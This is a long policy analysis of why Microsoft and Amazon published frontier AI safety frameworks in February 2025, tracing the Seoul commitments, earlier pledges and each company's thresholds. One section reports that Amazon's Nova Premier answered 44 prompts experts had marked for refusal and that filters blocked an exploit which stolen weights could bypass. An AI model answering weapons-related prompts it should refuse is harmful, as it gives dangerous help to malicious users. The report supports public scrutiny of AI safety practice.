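# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the timing of Microsoft's and Amazon's 2025 safety frameworks

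## Two frameworks in one month, and three explanations

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises that the UK and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, agreed to them at the start, and four more had joined by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a policy stating which severe risks the company will test its most capable models for and what it will do if it finds them. AWSInsider (2024) reported that May that the signatories aimed to publish in time for the next summit, in France in February 2025, though no law required them to meet that date.

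Microsoft and Amazon both published their frameworks in February 2025, and both cited the Seoul commitments near the top. The change log of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) dates the first version "[8] February 2025", with the day still in square brackets. Amazon (2025) wrote in a later technical report that it released its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* at the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February.

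Both companies already had experience with AI policy. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) traces the company's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rulebook for building AI products, back to 2019. The report also records 67 operations in 2024 by the company's central red team, which attacks AI systems to find out how they fail. In an earlier paper on governing AI, Microsoft said it had nearly 350 people working on responsible AI. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2024), issued "service cards" for Amazon's first Nova models in December 2024, describing intended uses, limitations and design choices under headings such as fairness, privacy and controllability.

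Neither company had published a threshold, meaning a stated level of risk or capability at which a model may not go ahead without further safeguards. Microsoft had something similar in private, but outsiders could not read it or check a model against it. In an October 2023 statement, reproduced in Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies*, Microsoft told the British government that it and OpenAI had "together defined capability thresholds that act as a trigger to review models". A joint Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board ran those reviews before a model's release, according to AGORA's catalogue entry on the same statement, *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023).

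The joint board reflects where the two companies stood in early 2024. Both relied mainly on partner models, meaning models that they sell or use but another developer makes. Microsoft relied on OpenAI's models and Amazon on Anthropic's. GeekWire reported that the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into such partnerships in January 2024 and sent compulsory requests for information to all four companies and to Google's parent, Alphabet. Microsoft also trained the small Phi models in-house, and Amazon trained the Titan family. None of these matched the most advanced systems of the day, and the Seoul text roughly defines a frontier model as one that does.

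| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Seven companies, Microsoft and Amazon among them, make voluntary AI safety pledges at the White House |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first safety framework |
| October 2023 | Microsoft describes its joint safety board with OpenAI to the British government |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies agree to the Seoul commitments |
| December 2024 | Amazon releases its first Nova models |
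| 2 February 2025 | The first obligations under the EU AI Act take effect |
| February 2025 | The Paris AI Action Summit meets; Microsoft and Amazon publish their frameworks |
| 30 April 2025 | Amazon reports that it has tested Nova Premier under its framework |
| August 2025 | The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models take effect |
| December 2025 | METR counts twelve companies with safety frameworks |
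| February 2026 | Microsoft revises its framework |

### What goes into a safety framework

A safety framework consists mainly of conditional promises. The company names a dangerous capability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests its models against that threshold. If a model comes near the threshold, the company adds safeguards against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and against misuse by customers. If the safeguards fall short, it holds the model back.

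Microsoft and Amazon both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers. The forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without further safeguards. Developers then apply an "acceptable training or deployment threshold" to decide whether training or deployment may go ahead. A developer can therefore still release a model that reaches the capability threshold, provided safeguards reduce the risk enough.

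All twelve safety frameworks that METR compared describe some safeguards at deployment, nine set capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. The most common dangers they cover are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and Microsoft and Amazon both cover all three. METR is also a participant in this work, since it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and Amazon thanks it for feedback on the draft.

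### One model, two reviews

A safety framework calls for frontier risk assessment, which tests a model for capabilities that could contribute to mass harm. Responsible-AI review is an older and broader practice in which a company checks its AI products for harms such as bias, privacy breaches and everyday misuse. The two can look alike from outside because in both, people give a model difficult prompts and score its replies. Amazon did both for Nova Premier, an in-house model it documented in April 2025, and reported them under separate headings.

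Amazon based its responsible-AI review on eight dimensions, including safety, privacy, veracity and transparency. Staff ran internal benchmarks to see whether the model consistently rejected unsafe or ambiguous prompts. They also ran public benchmarks such as BOLD, which measures bias in open-ended text, and StrongREJECT, which measures how well a model resists attempts to persuade it to answer prompts it should refuse. Two outside firms, ActiveFence and Innodata, tested the model for hate speech, political misinformation and extremism. Harms like these are common, and how serious they are depends a good deal on who uses the product and where. Amazon used the findings to improve the model before launch.

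The frontier risk assessment was narrower and tested only whether Nova Premier had any capability at or above a threshold in Amazon's framework. A model reaches the weapons threshold if it would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon" (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) by giving help beyond what published research and existing tools already provide. Researchers call this extra help uplift. Evaluators can measure it with a controlled trial, in which one group attempts a task with the model and another without it.

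*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, a paper by Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues at Amazon, compares the model with its predecessor, Nova Pro. Nova Premier scored 0.84 on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, only two percentage points higher than Nova Pro. On a test of finding the planted error in a laboratory procedure, it scored 0.48 and Nova Pro scored 0.34. The consultancy Nemesys Insights then chose 120 prompts on synthetic biology, microbiology and delivery systems. Three specialists scored each reply without seeing one another's scores or knowing in advance where the reply came from.

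That is what blind scoring usually means, though Krishna and colleagues use the term without describing their procedure. The model answered 78 of the prompts directly, including 44 that the experts had marked as ones it should definitely refuse.

Those 44 answers are failures by the standards of a responsible-AI review, but the model passed the frontier risk assessment. The specialists rated its direct answers highly accurate but only moderately complete. Nemesys concluded, from what it called a limited exploratory analysis, that the capability the model showed was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross Amazon's threshold for biological threats.

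The reviews overlap in practice. Amazon classifies some of its weapons testing as responsible AI work, including an exercise in which Deloitte tested knowledge that could help someone develop biological weapons. In one hacking exercise, content filters stopped the model before it produced a working exploit, and Krishna and colleagues treat this as limiting the danger. The result should count for little as a measure of raw capability, because a thief who stole the weights could run the model without the filters.

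Microsoft makes a similar division. Its general AI governance programme covers all the models it develops, and only the most capable also undergo frontier risk assessment. A company can therefore run a large responsible-AI programme for years without writing down a level of capability at which it would stop. The size of the two companies' programmes does not explain why the frameworks appeared.

### Three questions in the word "trigger"

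The question of what triggered the two frameworks combines three questions that may have different answers: why each document exists, why it appeared in February 2025 rather than the previous autumn or the following summer, and why it covers some risks and models but not others. When someone files a tax return on the last permitted day, for example, the law explains why there is a return, the deadline explains the date, and the person's income explains the figures.

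The companies' own accounts mostly address why the documents exist. Microsoft writes that its framework "has its genesis in" the Seoul commitments. Amazon's phrase, "Consistent with", is weaker and would also fit a document it had meant to write anyway. The accounts also vary. Microsoft's transparency report repeats that the framework originated in the Seoul commitments, but lists it among new policies that were part of the company's preparation for laws such as the EU AI Act. Krishna and colleagues tie Amazon's framework to commitments made in Paris, and their summary doesn't mention Seoul. A company also benefits from crediting a public promise it kept, so these statements need to be checked against dates and conduct.

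### What each explanation would lead one to expect

Three possible explanations are the Paris deadline, the companies' own models, and coming regulation. All three could be partly right. For example, the promise to publish by the Paris deadline might explain why the frameworks came out that month, while each company's models might explain what its framework covers.

The signatories had promised to define the point at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless mitigated, and to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit. If that deadline prompted the frameworks, publication would cluster in the days around 10 February 2025, among companies with little else in common and whether or not they had a model to launch. Comparable companies outside the commitments would mostly publish nothing. The frameworks would follow the headings of the Seoul text and go little further, and signatories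 that missed the summit might never publish. Companies that joined late need separate treatment because they had less time to write a framework. The UK government was still adding names to its page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025.

If in-house models prompted the frameworks, each company should have published shortly before releasing its first in-house model strong enough to need a framework, and the framework should cover in-house models but not partner models. A company that only resells partner models can leave much of the testing for severe risks to the developer, but that is harder once it trains its own models near the frontier. A signatory that published without planning such a model would count against this explanation. Anthropic's framework of September 2023 predates the Seoul commitments, which shows that a frontier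 developer may write one without having made them.

Amazon's dates fit almost any explanation. The first Nova models came out two months before the framework, and the report on Nova Premier came out less than three months after it, but this closeness alone proves little. A better test is whether Amazon applied the framework to a finished model before deciding to release it, and whether the result could have changed the decision.

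Coming regulation is harder to test as an explanation, since a company can act on a law before it binds. In its simplest form, the explanation predicts that the frameworks would appear near the date a law required them. The EU AI Act's first obligations took effect on 2 February 2025, within days of both frameworks, but as Microsoft describes them, they concerned AI literacy and a ban on practices such as social scoring, which are unrelated to thresholds for severe risk. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August, so a company preparing only for those could have waited another six months.

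In a looser version of this explanation, companies write early to get ahead of the rules or to influence them, so the date does little to test it. Evidence would have to come from the law's vocabulary and risk categories appearing in the text, similar documents from companies that face the law but never agreed to the Seoul commitments, and revisions that follow legislation. Microsoft has made one such revision. In the change log of its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the company links the update to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and to new laws in California and New York. All three texts were finalized after February 2025, so they can explain the first version only if Microsoft wrote it in anticipation of similar rules.

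## The 2023 pledges and what the Seoul commitments added

Governments asked Microsoft and Amazon for safety promises twice in 2023, before either company signed the Seoul commitments. In July the White House obtained voluntary pledges from seven AI companies, including both of them. In September the British government asked leading AI companies, again including both, to publish their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Much of the Seoul text comes from the July pledges and the September request. If either company had already promised or published thresholds by the end of 2023, the Seoul commitments could hardly be the reason its framework exists.

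### The White House pledges of July 2023

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight pledges. The companies promised to red-team their models using staff and outsiders, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward people who report vulnerabilities. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, publish reports on significant new models, research societal risks, and build systems that help with problems such as climate change and cancer.

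The red-teaming pledge came closest to a safety framework. Companies were to pay particular attention to whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to obtain, helps attackers find and exploit software flaws, can control physical equipment, or can copy itself. Safety frameworks later covered several of the same dangers. But a company could keep this pledge by testing for them and publishing what it found, without deciding in advance which results would stop a release.

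The pledges also covered very few models. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to ones "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as models a new one would have to surpass. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that a new model only as capable as GPT-4 would not be covered. Titan's inclusion is weak evidence that Amazon's model matched GPT-4. The list included no model trained by Microsoft.

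Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and the White House changed the test for which models their pledges covered. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the pledges now applied to any new model more powerful than the signatory's own best. That wording would have covered any Amazon model more powerful than Titan, but it didn't apply to Amazon, which had signed in July.

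Wang and colleagues also checked whether companies kept the pledges. They turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for public evidence up to 31 December 2024. Microsoft satisfied 22 of the 30 and Amazon 20, while the average for all sixteen companies that had signed by then was about 16. At that point, about six weeks before Microsoft's and Amazon's frameworks came out, only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming in every risk area that the pledge listed. Microsoft and Amazon may have done the tests privately, since the scores measure only what companies disclosed. Wang and colleagues found that nobody had set up a way to monitor the pledges, so outsiders had to piece the evidence together.

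The companies meant the pledges to last until regulation covered the same issues, and the White House called them a first step towards binding obligations. The companies therefore made the pledges with regulation in mind, well before the EU AI Act's dates were known.

### What the UK asked before Bletchley

The British request covered nine areas, six of which overlapped with the July pledges. The first on the list was "responsible capability scaling", which the White House had not asked for. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (2023) explained that a company doing this would set out in advance which risks it would monitor, whom it would notify if it found them, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow or pause its work. The UK government had therefore described the core of a safety framework seven months before Seoul.

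The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) went into more detail, suggesting that companies choose risk thresholds in advance and commit to specific safeguards at each one. A company would assess the remaining risk after adding the safeguards, and would prepare to pause if they were not in place. The thresholds should be specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. Because a model might pass a threshold between tests, the government suggested "buffer" thresholds that would prompt action earlier. It also suggested informing the authorities when a model reached a threshold, and again before deployment.

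The government acknowledged that nobody could yet write a set of tests that would reliably detect every risk. It described its paper as a menu of practices and mandated none of them. But it did directly ask the companies for any draft or enacted policy on increasingly capable models, including the conditions under which they would consider it unsafe to continue deployment or development. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) reproduces the question. The answer was an obvious place for a company to give any thresholds it was willing to share.

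### Microsoft's answer

Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023) presents the company's answer as an update on work already under way. The full answer, which AGORA reproduces, relies heavily on OpenAI. Microsoft wrote that it worked closely with OpenAI on frontier models and that the two companies' answers should be read together. For a policy on developing more capable models, it pointed to one that OpenAI was still writing.

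Microsoft gave more detail on deployment, particularly on its joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI. The two companies established the board's processes in 2021 and had used them for several frontier models, including GPT-4. Before a review, staff drew on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's experience to document how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. Microsoft then ran a separate review once the model was in a product, where it could add further safeguards and measure their effect.

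The unpublished "capability thresholds" determined only when the board would review a model. Microsoft did not say what findings would lead the board to refuse a release. Microsoft's answer shows that the company had a review process for frontier models, but it contains no threshold in the sense that the Seoul commitments later used.

Microsoft wrote that it and OpenAI had set up the board's processes "well ahead of regulation or external commitments mandating the same". If so, Microsoft did not need a government's prompting to review frontier models, though this leaves open why it later published a policy. Microsoft also said it was preparing to bring in outside red-teamers to test "new and highly capable foundation models that may be trained by Microsoft", including for biosecurity and cybersecurity risks. It was already thinking about risky in-house models more than a year before its framework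 appeared. But it tied this testing to its July pledge, so the passage doesn't separate the influence of the models from that of the promises.

### Amazon's answer

Amazon began its answer on capability scaling by calling the measurement of frontier capabilities "an evolving science". It said AWS assessed its Titan models through use-case analysis, threat modelling and red-teaming, and compared the risk with a baseline, such as the likelihood and severity of harm by a malicious actor with only internet access. Amazon concluded that Titan posed no added safety risk by that measure.

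This is the idea of uplift, which Amazon used again in the weapons threshold of its 2025 framework. In 2023 Amazon named the comparison but did not say how much extra risk would be too much. It said that before it and other researchers could measure capabilities objectively, they would need a shared definition of "capability", a better understanding of how capability relates to risk, and provable ways to limit what a model does. Amazon did not promise a policy or give a date for one. Its discussion of capability scaling covered only Titan, although its Bedrock service also sold access to Anthropic's Claude and other partner models.

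Amazon did make product launches conditional on security tests. AWS tried to break into new products before launch, and staff had to mitigate all significant security risks before releasing a service. But Amazon had published no such rule for dangerous capabilities in a model.

### How reviewers scored the answers

Shortly after the companies published their answers, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared them with the 42 practices in the government's paper. The 15 researchers gave each company two points for each practice it clearly met, one for a possible match and none for a failure.

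| Company | Share of possible points |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| OpenAI | 74% |
| Amazon | 58% |
| Meta | 48% |

Microsoft scored well on security and lost most of its points on capability scaling because it referred readers to OpenAI's unfinished policy. Amazon's answer was shorter and less detailed than the others, with a strong section on the physical security of its data centres and a weak one on reporting and sharing information. Only Anthropic had published a capability-scaling policy. This difference is hard to see in the total scores, because capability scaling was one of nine areas and a company could make up for a low score there with higher scores elsewhere.

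MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) contains two further rankings, by Nate Soares and Matthew Gray. Both placed Microsoft above Amazon and below Anthropic and OpenAI, and Soares thought none of the policies were close to adequate. Gray mistakenly wrote that Microsoft never brought up biological risks, but Microsoft's plan for outside red-teaming names biosecurity. These were quick readings, and Soares judged the companies from the view that AI development should pause indefinitely. Still, reviewers with quite different standards agreed that Microsoft ranked above Amazon.

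### What the signatories promised in Seoul

The sixteen original signatories of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France". The commitments gave no calendar date for this deadline, but the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) put the summit in "early 2025". The companies ultimately had a little under nine months to publish.

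The signatories also affirmed eight existing best practices, from red-teaming to building AI that addresses the world's greatest challenges. These are the eight White House pledges in the same order, with small changes of wording, so this part of the text added almost nothing new for a company that had signed in July 2023.

The new promises fall under three outcomes. Paragraphs I to V cover managing risk, paragraph VI internal accountability, and paragraphs VII and VIII openness to outsiders.

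| Paragraph | What the signatory promises to do |
|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and check whether its models have reached them |
| III | Explain how it will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased weights |
| IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and hold the model back if safeguards fall short |
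| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all of this |
| VI | Keep the promises in I to V, and assign people and resources to the work |
| VII | Tell the public how it is carrying out the commitments |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its framework, "if at all" |

Several of these promises allow a company to do little. Under paragraph VII, it may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. It should then share the details with trusted actors such as its home government, "as appropriate". A company could comply with paragraph VIII by reporting that no outsiders take part. Signatories may also change their approach as the science develops, provided they announce the changes and give reasons.

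### Thresholds and the promise to hold back

Paragraph II of the Seoul text is the most demanding for a company that has never written a safety framework. The company must set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless it adequately mitigated them. It must check whether a model has reached a threshold and monitor how close the model is to one. It should choose the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including its home government as appropriate, and in line with international agreements the government has joined. It should also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of when a model would pose an intolerable risk.

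The commitments let a company define a threshold by the model's capabilities, estimated risk, existing safeguards, where people will use the model, or a mixture of these. The only general test is that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". This is looser than the UK's October 2023 suggestion that several observers should be able to agree on the answer. The text also does not define "severe" or list the risks a framework must cover. A company could satisfy paragraph II with thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks, or for a different set of risks. The Seoul commitments may therefore explain why a company had thresholds at all, but something else must explain which risks it chose.

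Under Paragraph IV, the company must set out what it will do if a model's risks meet or exceed a threshold. It may continue developing or deploying the model only if the company itself judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot apply safeguards that keep the risk below the threshold.

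Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that would let a non-expert build a biological weapon, and tests show that its new model reaches that threshold. The company adds filters that block dangerous answers, restricts access and tightens security around the weights. It then estimates how likely it is that someone could still misuse or steal the model. If the company finds the remaining risk low enough, it may release the model. If no available safeguard lowers the risk enough, it must stop, even if training has already cost a great deal.

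This example also shows a gap between the two paragraphs. The model still exceeds a capability threshold after the company has added its filters. The company therefore needs a second standard, like the Frontier Model Forum's "acceptable" threshold, to apply paragraph IV. The Seoul text doesn't separately require companies to publish one, so a company can publish precise capability thresholds and still decide almost entirely at its own discretion whether to release a model.

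Later evidence suggests that companies did leave this standard vague. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of published frameworks, scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies often used subjective words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Most also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks not yet identified.

### What was new, and what was missing

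Little in paragraphs I to V was new. In October 2023, the UK had suggested risk assessments, thresholds, safeguards linked to those thresholds and preparations to pause. In Seoul, companies that had received these suggestions as options promised to carry them out and to set them out in one identifiable document, by a deadline that outsiders could check. The two governments published a list of the companies that had promised.

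These features mattered more for Microsoft and Amazon, which had never published a framework and now had to, than for some other signatories. Anthropic already had a framework, and OpenAI had adopted its Preparedness Framework in 2023. The UK government allowed for this when it wrote that companies would publish frameworks "where they have not done so already".

The contrast with Bletchley is some of the better evidence that the Seoul promise made a difference. In autumn 2023 the British government asked both companies when they would consider a model unsafe to deploy. Neither published a threshold in reply, or in the seven months before Seoul. At Seoul, both promised to publish a safety framework by a set deadline, and both did so within nine months. But they might have published in 2025 anyway, because over the same period Amazon's own models improved, the EU passed its AI Act, and researchers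 had more time to work on the measurement problems that Amazon had raised.

The signatories faced no penalty for breaking the promise. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Joins Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Other Tech Giants in AI Safety* (2024) noted that the pledges carried no legal weight. The Seoul text also names no one to decide whether a framework is good enough or whether a company has followed it. There was already reason to worry about compliance. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) recalled that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release, and that, according to Politico, three had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024. When Computer Weekly asked the government when it would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson replied that the Seoul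 agreements "speak for themselves".

Governments had not fixed a required level of safety either, so in May 2024 each company still had to decide for itself how much danger was unacceptable. On the final day of the summit, 27 countries and the EU set a goal of developing shared risk thresholds before the meeting in France, according to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. Their examples of severe risk included AI helping malicious actors acquire chemical or biological weapons and AI evading human oversight.

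The commitments carried no penalty and no outside body judged compliance, so a signatory that fell short risked mainly embarrassment. That risk was greatest for a company that published nothing, since anyone could compare the list of signatories with the documents available when the summit opened. A weak framework would be much harder to criticize, because telling a weak threshold from a strong one takes expertise. Companies therefore had a clear reason to publish something by February 2025, but much less reason to make it demanding.

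### Did a company without a frontier model owe a framework?

The Seoul commitments apply only to "frontier AI", which they define as general-purpose models or systems that can perform many kinds of task and "match or exceed" the abilities of the most advanced models. Few models can meet this definition at any one time, and Microsoft's Phi and Amazon's Titan did not in May 2024, so it is debatable whether the commitments required the two companies to produce a framework.

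On a narrow reading, the Seoul commitments did not apply to a company until it trained a frontier model. The signatories promised to assess and manage the risks of "their frontier AI models and systems", and a company that has none has nothing to test or hold back. In October 2023, the UK government had similarly written that practices such as capability scaling were developed specifically for frontier AI and not designed for less capable systems. The model-specific parts of the White House pledges also applied only once a company built something beyond the existing frontier.

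On a broad reading, every signatory had to publish a framework by the Paris summit, whatever models it had built. The promise to publish applies to "the above organisations", which means all sixteen, and it has a deadline but no condition about the models they own. The UK government read it that way, writing that the companies "will each publish safety frameworks". This reading also makes practical sense. A framework is most useful if the company writes it before training a dangerous model, because a company that sets its thresholds after seeing the test results can choose ones that its model passes.

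Partner models complicate both readings. Microsoft had built GPT-4 into Bing Chat, and Amazon sold access to Claude through Bedrock. If "their frontier AI models and systems" includes products built on another developer's model, the commitment to produce a framework applied to Microsoft even on the narrow reading, and perhaps to Amazon too. "Their" more naturally means what a company made itself, though Microsoft did make the Bing Chat system around OpenAI's model. The signatories did not specify how a developer and a reseller should divide the work.

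The broad reading fits the duty to publish a framework better, because that promise is unconditional and the government that announced it described it that way. The narrow reading fits the duties to test models and hold them back, which cannot apply until a frontier model exists. Together, the two readings mean that Microsoft and Amazon each owed a framework by February 2025 and would have to apply it once one of their models came within its scope. The deadline cannot hold literally for companies that joined late. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit.

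If the broad reading is right, the promise is enough to explain why a company without a frontier model would publish by the summit. If the narrow reading is right, such a company published earlier than it had to, which makes its plans for future models a more likely reason.

### What Microsoft and Amazon said on signing

Both companies described the Seoul commitments as a continuation of earlier work. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in the UK government's announcement that the company had begun its approach to safe and trustworthy AI in 2016. He called the commitments "an important acknowledgement" of how safety frameworks must help address risks at the frontier, and said the industry must keep adapting its policies and frameworks. Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*, written for the 2023 White House pledges, had also traced the programme to 2016,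 describing it as the work of "the last seven years".

David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, said that the commitments were "in many ways" the "culmination of a multi-year effort" to set global norms for frontier AI. If Amazon had been working towards such norms for years, the summit may have settled only the form and date of a policy that the company would have written anyway. Amazon's record gives this some support. It had endorsed the White House pledges, answered the UK's request, and promised the new US AI Safety Institute $5 million in computing credits for tools to evaluate models.

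But Zapolsky was talking about an effort to establish norms, and a company can discuss norms for years without drafting thresholds for its own models. Amazon had published none when he spoke. Some of its involvement was also recent, since it joined the Frontier Model Forum only in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, while Microsoft had been a founding member in July 2023, according to Wang and colleagues.

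Statements written for a government's announcement are weak evidence of motive, since each company has reason to present a new promise as something it already believed in. Their omissions may be more informative. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, said the company looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the summit in France. Zapolsky agreed that companies should be transparent about how they manage frontier risks, and Smith spoke of safety frameworks in general, but neither mentioned a framework that his own company was writing.

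## Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft writes in the document's second sentence that the framework "has its genesis in the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments". This is the most direct evidence tying the document to Seoul. In 2023 and again in Seoul, Microsoft had described its safety work as something it began by itself, but here it credited a promise announced by two governments.

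The sentence shows that Microsoft had the Seoul text in mind and was willing to let readers compare the two documents. It can't show what Microsoft would have done without the promise. The company already had unpublished capability thresholds with OpenAI in 2023 and might eventually have published some of its own. Microsoft's account is good evidence of why the framework exists, but it doesn't explain the choice of risks, thresholds or models, for which the framework's contents are better evidence.

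### The publication date

Microsoft's change log contains the date "[8] February 2025". Writers often put square brackets around a detail they still have to confirm, and Microsoft seems never to have gone back to confirm the day. In its 2026 revision, Microsoft dates the first version only to "February 2025".

8 February was a Saturday, two days before the Paris summit opened. In a later policy paper, Microsoft wrote that it announced the framework "during the Paris AI Action Summit", which implies 10 February or just after. Both dates could be right if Microsoft put the document online at the weekend and publicized it at the summit. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer, referred to the framework the following week in *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit*, so it was out by then. The most likely date is 8 February, but this is unconfirmed.

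The difference hardly affects whether Microsoft met the deadline. The signatories had promised to publish "by" the summit, while the UK government said they would release their thresholds "ahead of" it. Publication on 8 February satisfies both wordings, while publication on the opening day arguably satisfies only "by". The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit that tracked the promises, treated 10 February as the deadline.

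### Which models come into scope

Microsoft doesn't test every model for dangerous capabilities. It starts with a screening step, which it calls a "leading indicator assessment", and a model can qualify for screening in three ways:

- A team at Microsoft is optimizing the model for frontier capabilities.
- Microsoft otherwise expects that the model may have them.
- Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, uses more than 10^26 FLOP.

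Ten thousand chips that each carry out 400 trillion operations a second would take about nine and a half months, running continuously, to reach 10^26 operations.

The compute rule can bring a powerful model into the process even if nobody at Microsoft expected it to be powerful. Microsoft calls the link between pre-training compute and performance imperfect and says it will revisit the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Training methods become more efficient, and developers can improve a model by letting it compute for longer before it answers. A model that gained most of its ability in these ways might stay below the threshold, and would then enter the process only if staff were aiming for frontier capabilities or expected them.

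A footnote defines a model as having "frontier capabilities" if it makes a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one of six general abilities, or goes beyond the frontier in most of them. This is narrower than the Seoul definition, which also includes models that only "match" the most advanced ones.

Suppose Microsoft's new model scores 60% on a hard science test, the same as a rival's best model, and matches it on everything else. Microsoft's model is a frontier model under the Seoul definition, but it lacks frontier capabilities under Microsoft's definition. Microsoft would probably screen it, since its developers were presumably aiming for the frontier, but the rule requiring a deeper assessment of models with frontier capabilities would not apply. If the rival's model could already help someone make a pathogen, Microsoft's might be able to give the same help without Microsoft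 ever having tested for it.

Microsoft could reply that a model no better than existing ones adds little danger. This argument is reasonable if anyone can download the rival's model, but weaker if the rival has restricted access or added strong filters. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* raises a related concern that if companies measure risk relative to competitors, all their standards could weaken together.

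The scope rule is also unclear about partner models. Read literally, "any model" that Microsoft expects to have frontier capabilities could include one of OpenAI's. But Microsoft refers to "Microsoft's most advanced AI models" and promises tests during pre-training, which it could run only on a model it was training or could access at that stage. The framework doesn't mention OpenAI or the two companies' joint review board. It therefore seems to be mainly for in-house models, though it doesn't name any. Whether Phi or the later MAI models qualified depends on their size and performance.

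### From screening to a rating

The screening covers general reasoning, scientific and mathematical reasoning, reasoning over long texts, spatial understanding, autonomy and planning, and advanced software engineering. Microsoft treats these capabilities as precursors to dangerous ones because it assumes that a model able to give serious help with a weapon or a cyberattack will probably also perform unusually well on general tests.

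Microsoft sets three conditions for the tests it uses. The best models should typically score below 70%, because a test that every strong model gets almost entirely right can't reveal a jump in ability. Each test must measure an advanced ability, such as mathematical reasoning, rather than a particular application, such as predicting financial markets. It also needs enough questions to average out the variation in a model's answers between runs. Microsoft doesn't name any of the tests, so outsiders can't repeat the screening.

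Staff run the screening during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment, and then at least every six months. Repeat screening is needed because developers can improve a finished model by training it further or connecting it to new tools. Microsoft acknowledges that general tests are a stand-in for tests of dangerous capabilities, and says it intends to move towards screening for those capabilities directly.

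If a model shows frontier capabilities, evaluators move on to the deeper assessment, which tests whether it can help with CBRN weapons or cyberattacks and whether it has advanced autonomy. They must try to bring out everything the model can do, using methods such as fine-tuning it on the task, improving the prompts, giving it tools or having several copies work together. Their effort should reflect the resources of the people who might misuse the model, with more work to represent a well-funded group than a lone amateur. Evaluators also record how reliable their methods are, and outside experts take part "as appropriate".

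Microsoft then considers circumstances outside the model, including how much more the model helps than existing tools and freely downloadable models do. It gives each danger a rating of low, medium, high or critical.

Microsoft calls this the "pre-mitigation" score, meaning the score before it adds safeguards. But at this stage staff also consider the effect of "potential system-level mitigations", so they could give a model a lower score because of safeguards it doesn't yet have. Microsoft doesn't explain how to separate the pre-mitigation score from the effect of these potential safeguards.

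### The thresholds

The table summarizes the levels Microsoft sets for each danger. Microsoft can deploy a model rated low or medium under its ordinary responsible-AI rules, but a high or critical rating requires further review and safeguards. The threshold, as the Seoul commitments use the term, therefore falls between medium and high.

| Rating | Weapons | Cyberattack | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
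| Low | Doesn't respond, or gives only public information | Helps gather public information but can't meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Completes a few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person under an hour |
| Medium | Gives an expert some help with developing a known threat | Helps a low-skilled person with simple attacks such as phishing by automating parts of the preparation | Completes software tasks worth a few hours of human work, but needs a person to deal with complex errors or changed conditions |
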